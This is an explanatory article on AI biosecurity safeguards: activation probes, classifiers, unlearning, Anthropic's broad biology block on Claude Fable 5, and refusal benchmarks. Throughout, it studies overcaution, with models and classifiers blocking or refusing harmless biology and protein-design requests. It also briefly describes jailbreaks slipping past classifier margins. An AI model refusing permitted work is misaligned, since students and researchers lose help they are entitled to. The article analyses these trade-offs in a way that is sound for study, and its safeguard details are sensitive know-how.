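Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights, and *b* is a constant. The system flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic first converts the score into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a toy model has only two activations, and for some request they are 2 and −1. If the weights are 1.5 and 0.5 and *b* is −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and *p* is about 0.82. A system that blocks requests with *p* above 0.5 would block this one, and a system that blocks only above 0.9 would answer it.

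Developers find the weights by training the probe on examples labelled harmful or harmless, without changing the language model. The two groups are linearly separable if some combination of weights and threshold puts all the harmful examples on one side and all the harmless ones on the other. Separability depends on the examples, so it can disappear when researchers choose harder ones.

A probe adds little computation because the model already computes its activations to write an answer, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. For a model with 46 layers, Anthropic estimates that a probe reading all of them needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. This makes it practical for a provider to run a probe on every conversation.

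A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the labels, but not that the model uses it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the signals to Claude's "gut intuitions", which suggests more than a probe can establish. To show that a signal affects a model's behaviour, researchers would have to change it and see whether the answers changed.

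*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models after training on only 100 examples of each. But the probes' weights depended on how the researchers summarised a prompt's activations. One probe used the activations at the last token, and another used the highest value that each activation reached anywhere in the prompt. Both worked, yet their weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, and removing the signal behind the last-token probe left the other nearly intact. This is a reason for caution, because the probes had not found a single internal "harm detector".

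### How Anthropic and OpenAI use probes

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, uses a probe to decide which exchanges need a closer look. The probe runs on every exchange while Claude is writing. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which reads the question and answer together because an answer can look harmless until one knows what the user asked. The system then combines the two scores:

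final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tested this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. So more than 99% of the queries sent to the classifier would still have received an answer.

Anthropic compared four designs. It paid outsiders to attack each one, and counted a weakness as serious if a single attack method got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions.

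| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

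The probe's clearest benefit is that it adds little computing. Anthropic puts the increase at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for its 2025 system. The probe's security result is also the best of the four, but it is based on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could easily be higher or lower.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it had reported for the 2025 system. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. Both designs that used a single kind of text classifier on the whole exchange also refused fewer queries than the design with the probe. On harmless scientific requests, which matter more to a biology tutor than average traffic does, Anthropic found that the probe alone flagged more than the text classifiers did.

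Still, combining the probe with a text classifier cancelled out more mistakes than combining two text classifiers. This is because, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

According to OpenAI, the activation classifiers in the two more capable GPT-5.6 models help with the topic check described above and can also intervene during generation to stop an unsafe answer. Detecting the topic is easier for a probe, since biology differs from most other subjects in many ways at once. To interrupt an answer correctly, a system has to tell dangerous biology from harmless biology. OpenAI's recall figures are for the whole monitoring system, so they don't show how well the activation classifiers do either job.

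### Google's test with harmless lookalikes

Google has published more detailed error rates, though for cyberattacks instead of biology. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with attacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They tested the probes on ordinary prompts and on harmless security questions that resemble attack requests, such as a student's question about how hackers got into a company in a well-known case.

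They compared their chosen probe with two of Google's language models, which read the text of each request and judged it:

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless lookalikes wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |

The probe was about ten times as likely to flag a lookalike as an ordinary prompt. But the language models also flagged lookalikes more often than ordinary prompts, and Flash flagged twice as many lookalikes as the probe while missing the same share of attacks. On this evidence, a probe reading activations separates attacks from lookalikes at least as well as a language model reading the text, using a tiny fraction of the compute. Neither is accurate enough to avoid flagging a security student's harmless questions.

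Some of these errors follow from Google's priorities. When Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold, they counted a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as a wrongly flagged lookalike. That makes sense for a general assistant, because few of its users ask about security. It makes less sense for a chemistry tutor, because many of its pupils' questions share vocabulary with questions about poisons.

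The results also depended on the form of the input. A simple linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, presumably because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The chosen probe, which scores a prompt by its most suspicious short passage, missed 3% of these attacks, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

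### Do probes detect purpose or wording?

Studies that use standard sets of harmful and harmless prompts often report strong results. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on one Llama model and reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. It concludes that the model already contains safety-relevant information in linearly separable form.

Results like these can be misleading if the harmful and harmless examples differ in more than their harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the collections used in training. Accuracy fell sharply on harmful requests from other collections, in one case from 99.4% to zero. Larger models had the same problem. A simple statistical method that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original test, so a probe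 could have done well there without detecting harm.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same sentence structure, such as by changing a request to make a bomb into a request to make bread. The probes classified between 63% and 92% of these as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless content in a different form, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running process.

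The training data in that study did not pair harmful requests with similar harmless ones, so training did little to make the probes learn anything better. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested the distinction more directly with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and a similar form, but one asks for help with something harmful and the other for help with legitimate work. Schwarz's example contrasts analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation with adapting it for an attack.

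Schwarz trained probes in five open-weight models on a broad mixture of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on the pairs without retraining. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on the broad mixture but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

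The probes did worse in practice than those scores suggest. With the thresholds from the broad mixture, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the prompts in XSTest, a standard collection of harmless questions that sound alarming, so a developer who had checked only XSTest would have thought the probes were ready to use.

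Yet within each pair, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of cases. A probe can rank pairs correctly and still be a poor filter. For example, it might give the harmful and harmless questions about nerve agents scores of 9 and 8, and those about insecticides 7 and 6. Any threshold low enough to block the harmful question about insecticides would also block the harmless one about nerve agents. The topic affects the score more than harmfulness does, and a filter has to use one threshold for every topic.

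Schwarz tried several remedies:

- New thresholds, chosen on other matched pairs, still left an average error of 23% to 33% across harmful and harmless requests.
- Other kinds of probe, trained on the same broad mixture, blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.
- Two methods fitted to a larger and more varied collection of about 3,000 requests caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other sets of pairs, they caught only 56% to 91%.
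- Probes trained on matched pairs did best. Their average error was 4% to 11%, and their AUROC stayed between 0.93 and 0.98 on two further sets of pairs.

The activations therefore contained a usable distinction, but a probe had to be trained on matched examples to learn it. Much of that distinction was also in the wording, since classifiers that used only words or sequences of letters reached an AUROC of about 0.95 after training on matched pairs. When Schwarz trained them on the broad mixture instead, their AUROC on the pairs fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing and well below the probes. So activations seem to carry some information about harmfulness that is harder to get from vocabulary alone.

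The pairs are an imperfect test. Language models wrote them, Schwarz was the only human reviewer, and an automated judge agreed that the two requests had a similar form in only 72% of cases. The pairs also test the purpose a request expresses, not the user's actual purpose. Two people who send a model the same conversation produce essentially the same activations, even if one is lying, so no probe can tell them apart.

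In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, studied probes for harmful intent in biology and chemistry. They found that probes like those in Constitutional Classifiers++ often raised false alarms when a sensitive term appeared in a harmless conversation, even though the training data included many harmless conversations about the same fields. They blamed the way such probes combine evidence, because a few high-scoring words could decide the result.

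To address this, they required suspicious signals from several passages. At a 1% false-positive rate, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. They also compared it with a version of the same Llama model fine-tuned to classify text. On a score that gives extra weight to low false-positive rates, the two were nearly equal in biology (82.2 for the probe and 82.4 for the text classifier), but the probe did better in chemistry (76.3 to 66.4).

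The improvement helps most when a harmless conversation contains an occasional alarming word. A pupil who mentions a nerve agent once while asking about enzymes should benefit. But the probe still did worse in long, technical conversations with professionals, the users who most need detailed answers. The technical terms in these conversations produce suspicious signals in many passages, much as harmful planning does.

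### What happens when developers remove the knowledge

Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model provide separate evidence about overlap. If a model stored this knowledge apart from harmless knowledge of the same field, developers could remove it without much effect on the model's answers to related questions.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM gives a model a removable module for each dual-use subject. During training, text about virology mainly changes the virology module, so deleting that module later removes most of what the model learned from the text. A provider could keep the module for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else.

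In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) measure how well this works by comparing each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.65 on some type of text means the model predicts it as well as the ordinary model did after 65% of its training. They first tried the method on children's stories, treating certain topics as the knowledge to control. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep and 0.94 on the rest of the stories. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, a topic it was meant to forget.

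The score of 0.61 on the forgotten topic is below the 0.65 scored by a model that had never seen a story about a deadline. That model had learned most of what it needed from other stories. Even removing a topic completely leaves behind whatever it shares with the rest of the training data, which in biology could be a great deal.

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, computer code and scientific papers. It had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as effectively as leaving that subject out of the training data, with little effect on general performance. The method also worked on models of other sizes, up to 5 billion parameters.

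These results show that one subject can be separated from others, which is easier than separating dangerous virology from harmless virology. With the module off, a biology tutor would lose the knowledge it needs for ordinary lessons on viruses along with anything dangerous. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they answered questions. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and it acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

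Two other methods try to draw a line within a subject. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, alters a model while protecting the activation patterns that harmless questions from the same field produce. *Mark, Don't Erase* describes Token Inoculation, which leaves the knowledge in place but trains the model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse the same questions without it. The provider never supplies the marker in normal use.

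Both studies measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions, and harmless knowledge with MMLU. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after each change. A score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal does not count as correct.

| Method and model | Hazardous questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, Qwen3.5-4B | Cybersecurity: 49.3% → 48.0% | All subjects: 73.9% → 72.9% |
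| Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, Granite-4.2-3B | Cybersecurity: 38.4% → 28.1% | All subjects: 52.4% → 32.3% |
| Token Inoculation, Qwen2.5-14B | Biology: 79.2% → 17.9% | Biology, virology and non-science subjects: 79.7% → 74.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training, Qwen2.5-14B | Biology: 79.2% → 1.9% | Same subjects: 79.7% → 47.9% |
| RMU, an older unlearning method, Qwen2.5-14B | Biology: 79.2% → 22.9% | Same subjects: 79.7% → 72.7% |

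Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning either left both general and hazardous knowledge almost intact or damaged both. On Granite, general knowledge fell by twice as many percentage points as hazardous knowledge. Ronchetti also reports that the altered models answered nearly all of the harmless questions matched to hazardous ones, but this measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a wrong one. The Granite model scored 99.8% on it despite losing 20 points of general knowledge.

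The method did change which requests some models answered. Qwen complied with 22.5% of hazardous requests before the change and 3.9% afterwards, and it still answered every matched harmless request. Since its score on the hazardous multiple-choice questions hardly moved, Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model toward refusing and does not erase the facts.

Token Inoculation has the best balance in the table, but its average on harmless questions includes subjects far from biology. A test with open-ended answers better shows the effect on harmless questions close to the hazardous ones. Correct answers fell from 42.7% to 5.3% on the hazardous questions and from 34.3% to 29.5% on harmless virology. After Token Inoculation, the model also refused 30.1% of the harmless virology questions, up from none. Since correct answers on these questions fell by only about five points,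 the original model must have gotten many of the refused questions wrong.

The researchers also looked at the activations just before the model answered. When they reduced these to the two dimensions along which the questions varied most, 43% of the harmless virology questions fell inside the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones. The full activations have 5,120 dimensions, so questions that overlap in these two might still be separable in others. Token Inoculation did separate some of them. In the multiple-choice version, the model refused 33 of the 166 harmless virology questions after Token Inoculation, compared with 97 after ordinary refusal training.

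That difference came from training the model on the hazardous answers as well as the refusals. The researchers also varied how many of those answers were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. As with Schwarz's probes, the line became clearer when training covered both sides of it, but a substantial share of harmless virology questions were still treated as hazardous.

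## What happened when Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions?

Every text classifier and probe described so far makes many mistakes when separating harmless virology from dangerous virology. A provider with a more capable model can either delay the release until its filters improve or release the model and block far more than necessary. Anthropic took the second option with Claude Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026.

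### A wider block, with a weaker model behind it

Anthropic's earlier classifiers covered only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work.

Anthropic's example was a test with adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. Several models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Models of Fable 5's class did better than software built to analyse proteins, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic concluded that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test did not show this directly, because it used a virus that medicine already relies on,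 and Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest trait to predict in this context. But the test shows why Anthropic doubted its old filter, because a routine gene therapy problem wouldn't look like a weapons question.

The new classifiers covered most requests about biology and chemistry, as well as cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model by distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

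A fallback model makes false positives less harmful. A pupil whose question about photosynthesis is blocked still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, and probably a good one. The difference between the two models is small for homework and much larger for advanced research. That difference also limits the help a malicious user can get, so a provider with a fallback can block more questions than one that simply refuses.

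Anthropic reported that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average is a poor measure of how often they affected biology users, because most sessions presumably had nothing to do with biology. If 3% of sessions were about biology, for example, Fable 5 could have fallen back in all of them and the average could still have been below 5%.

### The safety margin

Anthropic later explained the block with a diagram that arranges biology requests from clearly harmless, through very probably harmless and dual-use, to clearly harmful. The classifier's boundary falls somewhere in this range, and everything on the harmful side goes to the weaker model.

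A biology tutor's requests might range from harmless to harmful. Asking how leaves make sugar is clearly harmless, and asking how a hospital identifies the bacteria in a patient's sample is very probably harmless. Asking for help planning an experiment on a virus is dual-use, and asking for help making a weapon is harmful. Anthropic wants to block the last two. A perfect classifier could block only those, but real classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets the boundary closer to the harmless end and also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. These extra blocked requests make up the safety margin.

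Widening the margin blocks more harmless requests but lets fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic gives another reason for a wide margin when describing Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which had a much larger margin than those at any earlier launch. Many jailbreaks are narrow, so one that gets a request just past the classifier may only reach material inside the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. The same reasoning should apply to biology.

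The diagram arranges requests by how harmful they are, which is a simplification because a classifier can only go by how harmful they appear. Fable 5's first users found many plainly harmless questions that the classifier put on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Complaints about elementary questions

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to a June news report, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Another user asked Anthropic to let the model work on laboratory management software that had nothing to do with research. Silicon Canals reported blocks on questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. It also reported that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, set off the classifier in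 new sessions by typing only "Hello".

The greeting was probably not the cause. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A disease modeller's files might well contain enough biology to trigger a block. A tutor that loads a textbook chapter before answering a pupil could have the same problem.

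Complaints don't show how often the classifier made these mistakes. A small independent test from launch week, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a rough idea. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the academic exam mentioned earlier, and put them to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43:

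| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one in biology about natural selection among giraffes and one in chemistry about how many phases can be in equilibrium in a three-component mixture.

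The overall block rate of 36% depends on the testers' choice of subjects. Half the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, and the classifiers blocked 72% of those and none of the others. They let the computer security questions through even though Anthropic was at least as worried about cyberattacks. The testers suggest that the cybersecurity classifier may detect code and practical tasks rather than concepts, which would let a student's exam questions through.

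The testers also concluded that the classifier "fires harder" on introductory biology than on virology, but fifteen questions per subject are too few to establish that. Only four of the 30 questions got through, all of them about virology. If the classifier treated the two subjects alike, all four would come from the same subject about one time in ten (a two-sided Fisher exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.10). Even if the questions had been a random sample, which they weren't, the true block rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 100% for high-school biology and from about 45% to 92% for virology. The test is therefore good evidence that the launch classifier blocked most school biology, but weak evidence that it blocked more of it than virology. Even equal rates would be a poor result for a classifier meant to catch advanced research.

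These numbers could change, because Anthropic can retune a classifier without changing the model. The way the blocks appeared may matter more to anyone building a tutor. The testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and each block produced an error message about an apparent usage policy violation, with no answer from Opus 4.8. They warned that one such error could stop a larger automated job.

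A false positive does little harm only if the software then switches to another model. Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, now do this automatically unless the user turns it off. Developers who build on the API have to set it up themselves. If a school publisher forgot to, its biology tutor would sometimes give no answer.

The broad block also made Fable 5 harder for outsiders to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not evaluate it fully because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Any score that included the prompts passed to Opus 4.8 would partly have measured that older model.

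### The blocked CDC researchers

One widely repeated story about Claude and biology probably concerns a different Claude model. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't say which Claude model they were using.

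The dates make Fable 5 unlikely. *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026) covered the cruise ship outbreak on May 9, when it was already under way. The CDC announced the end of its response at a briefing on June 24 (*Transcript*, 2026). Between those dates, Fable 5 was available for only about three days, from its launch until Anthropic suspended it because of the export controls.

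Older Claude models could also stop harmless conversations. In May, an anonymous forum user, pell, posted *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, which included a notice from Opus 4.7 that its safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats". That is weak evidence about what happened at the CDC, but it fits the timing better. If the story is right, biology safeguards interfered with public-health work even before Anthropic widened them.

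### The August rewrite

After Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, retrained the classifier, and announced the result on August 7. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

Anthropic expected people to notice the change mostly in everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result means or how a cell works. It also promised health professionals more help with clinical tasks. If nearly every biology request fell back in June, and people kept asking the same kinds of questions, roughly 15 in 100 would still fall back after the change.

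The 85% figure does not show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier sent 1,000 requests to the weaker model and 10 of them were harmful. After an 85% fall, the new one would send 150. Those 150 could include all 10 harmful requests or only 5, and the fall would be 85% either way.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Its diagram shows the boundary moving toward the dual-use requests, which on its own would let more harmful requests through. Anthropic also says the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could make up for that. Outsiders would need miss rates for both versions on the same test to tell how much each change contributed.

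Fable 5 still passed dual-use requests to another model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among these requests, and concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A headline on *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the company as reopening biology. That was true for students and many doctors, but a virologist would have noticed much less difference.

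The announcement leaves unclear whether a biology tutor can cover how flu viruses change from year to year. Learning about biology is now supposed to work, but virology is on the list of subjects that fall back, and this lesson is both. Presumably Anthropic means research-level virology, but the published description doesn't include that limit.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The boundary does not seem to have changed with Fable 5.1. The October version of the help page gives a single list of blocked topics for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The list now includes drug design, which probably just makes explicit what Anthropic had already said in August about drug development. Anthropic warns that "a large fraction" of dual-use biology requests may fall back, which implies that some do not. The page doesn't cover Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether the newer model has the same boundary.

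Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including biology requests, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A user whose harmless question is blocked may therefore pay for the blocked request and then for the Opus answer, minus a credit for part of the cost of switching. In explaining these charges, Anthropic says that, as of September, biology was one of the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. That would be a remarkable improvement since June, but the page gives no figures. The claim could also be true across all traffic while biologists still saw frequent mistakes. The 5% figure at launch revealed little for the same reason.

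### Was it worth releasing the model early?

Anthropic defends the broad block by saying that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months. If so, biology users lost very little in June, because they would have been using Opus 4.8 either way, while programmers and analysts got the better model. The August revision came about two months after the launch, although nobody could use Fable 5 for nearly three weeks of that time.

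This argument is good, but it leaves out some mostly practical problems, such as automated jobs that failed with an error and researchers who had to work out why a greeting had triggered a biosecurity filter. These problems are real but small compared with everybody else going without the model for two months.

The comparison is less favourable if Anthropic could have launched with a better classifier. Its 2025 work had already shown that detailed descriptions of harmless requests reduce false positives, and it could have foreseen that pupils would ask about natural selection. The August rewrite took several weeks, and Anthropic might have been able to do some of that work before June. Anthropic would probably answer that each exception needs testing, because an attacker can try to disguise a dangerous request as a permitted one, and that a very broad block needs less testing. It had also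 doubled its cybersecurity safeguards staff in the month before launch by moving people from other teams, which suggests that biology was not the most urgent problem.

The August revision mainly helped the people who had lost the least from the block. A pupil asking about giraffes gets much the same explanation from Opus, the fallback model, as from Fable. The researchers who would gain most from Fable still get the fallback, and their loss could be large. Anthropic says its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable. These researchers' ordinary requests also most resemble the ones Anthropic fears, so a better-written constitution can do less for them. Anthropic plans to check who they are through trusted access.

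For everyone without that access, the early-release argument weakens with time. Blocking a field for two months while a classifier improves does little harm to biology compared with a delayed launch. But in October, four months after the launch, Anthropic's help page still advised against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology. By then, defending the block required a different argument, that the risk of misuse outweighs the research it prevents. Anthropic has argued that misuse could be catastrophic, but nobody outside the company can check how likely it thinks that is.

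## Do AI models refuse the right biology requests?

Anthropic's August figures show how much less often its new classifier sent biology questions to a weaker model, but not how many dangerous requests the classifier missed. A proper test of a boundary needs both harmless and dangerous requests, and three biology benchmarks published in 2026 include both.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, wrote *BioTIER*. *RefusalBench*, by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested how models respond to protein-design tasks. LatchBio, a biology software company, and American Wetware built BioSecBench-Refusal, which tests agents, meaning models that carry out longer jobs with software tools. In LatchBio's post about it, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware complains that using AI for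 bioengineering is frustrating every day.

| Benchmark | Harmless requests | Risky requests | Who set the labels | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BioTIER* | 144 questions | 398 questions in two tiers | 15 specialists wrote the questions, and reviewers had to agree on each one | 52 models |
| RefusalBench | 47 protein-design tasks | 47 borderline and 47 dual-use versions of the same tasks | Fixed rules applied to biological databases | 19 models |
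| BioSecBench-Refusal | 61 routine research tasks | 46 fictional tasks that hide a hazard | 14 specialists wrote the tasks | 16 combinations of a model and agent software |

### Two models with the same refusal rate

Suppose a test has ten biology requests, five harmless and five dangerous. Model A refuses only the dangerous ones, and Model B refuses only the harmless ones. Both refuse 50%, so they would tie in a ranking by total refusals, although A handles every request correctly and B gets every one wrong. A model that refused all ten would rank above both.

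The total also depends on the mix of requests. A perfect model would refuse half of this test, but only 1% of a test in which one request in 100 was dangerous. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J:

*J* = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Model A scores 1 and model B scores −1. A model that refuses everything, nothing or a random selection scores about 0.

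On identical prompts, the strict refusal rates in RefusalBench ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. A strict refusal is one that declines or deflects the task. Partial help with warnings doesn't count. These are some of the results:

| Model | All requests refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
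| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in total refusals and first on *J*. Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests but barely distinguished dangerous ones from harmless ones.

*J* also has a weakness, because it counts both errors equally. Grok missed 18.3% of the dual-use requests, while Opus 4.5 missed none but refused 29.9 percentage points more of the harmless ones. With equal numbers of each kind, Opus 4.5 is the better choice for anyone who thinks one miss is worse than about 1.6 wrongful refusals (29.9 / 18.3). If only one request in 10,000 were risky, the break-even point would be about 16,000 wrongful refusals per miss. Someone worried about a pandemic might still accept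 that many refusals to avoid one miss, but they couldn't decide that from *J*.

### Who decides what deserves a refusal?

All these scores depend on how the tasks are labeled. RefusalBench presents each task three times, with a different target each time. The version labeled harmless concerns a human protein. The version labeled borderline concerns a protein from an organism that needs a high-containment laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list. The version labeled dual-use concerns a toxin, or an organism that is on the US select-agent list or needs the highest containment.

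These rules are easy to repeat, but like other lists, they can misjudge individual cases. The dual-use tasks have legitimate research purposes. For example, designing a molecule that binds to a toxin could be a step toward an antidote. A model that helps with such a task loses points on *J*, even if a biosecurity expert would have wanted it to help. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only independent experts could say which refusals were justified.

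They also wrote 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. Each is a request for practical help toward an explicitly harmful result, with no medical or defensive purpose. When these replace the dual-use tasks in the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro's *J* rises from 0.13 to 0.92, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06. Gemini evidently refuses plainly harmful requests but helps with most research on dangerous organisms. Whether it is badly calibrated or sensibly permissive depends on which requests its critics think it should refuse.

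*BioTIER* has the firmest labels of the three. Its questions fall into three tiers:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a very narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. SecureBio would have models refuse these for everyone except vetted safety testers.
- Biomedical DURC (149 prompts) covers dual-use research of concern. SecureBio would let verified scientists have answers but not the general public.
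- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, including general ones about virology, biosafety and biological weapons. Models should always answer these.

All the writers had doctorates in relevant fields. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and stayed in the benchmark only if the reviewers agreed on it. Requiring agreement makes a model's mistakes easier to interpret, but it also removes requests that experts disagree about, so the benchmark can't test how models handle them. OpenAI has identified such disagreement as a weakness of its own policy.

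A bad score on the middle tier can also simply mean that a provider's policy is more permissive than SecureBio's.

LatchBio's specialists tagged each task with its biosafety level, type of organism and technical field. The post doesn't report how often they agreed on which tasks were dangerous.

### Results on openly risky requests

In *BioTIER*, models' refusal rates on risky prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of risky prompts and answered the smallest share of harmless ones, 76.3%.

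Most of those wrongful refusals involved questions near the boundary, such as harmless questions about a risky topic. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes from this that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is "real but bounded". That is reasonable for the models as a group, but less comforting for the biology tutor, because harmless questions about how viruses spread lie near the boundary.

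The tiers also contain smaller themes. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one theme, whose name SecureBio has kept private. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. A model can therefore refuse 95% of risky prompts overall and still have almost no protection on one subject.

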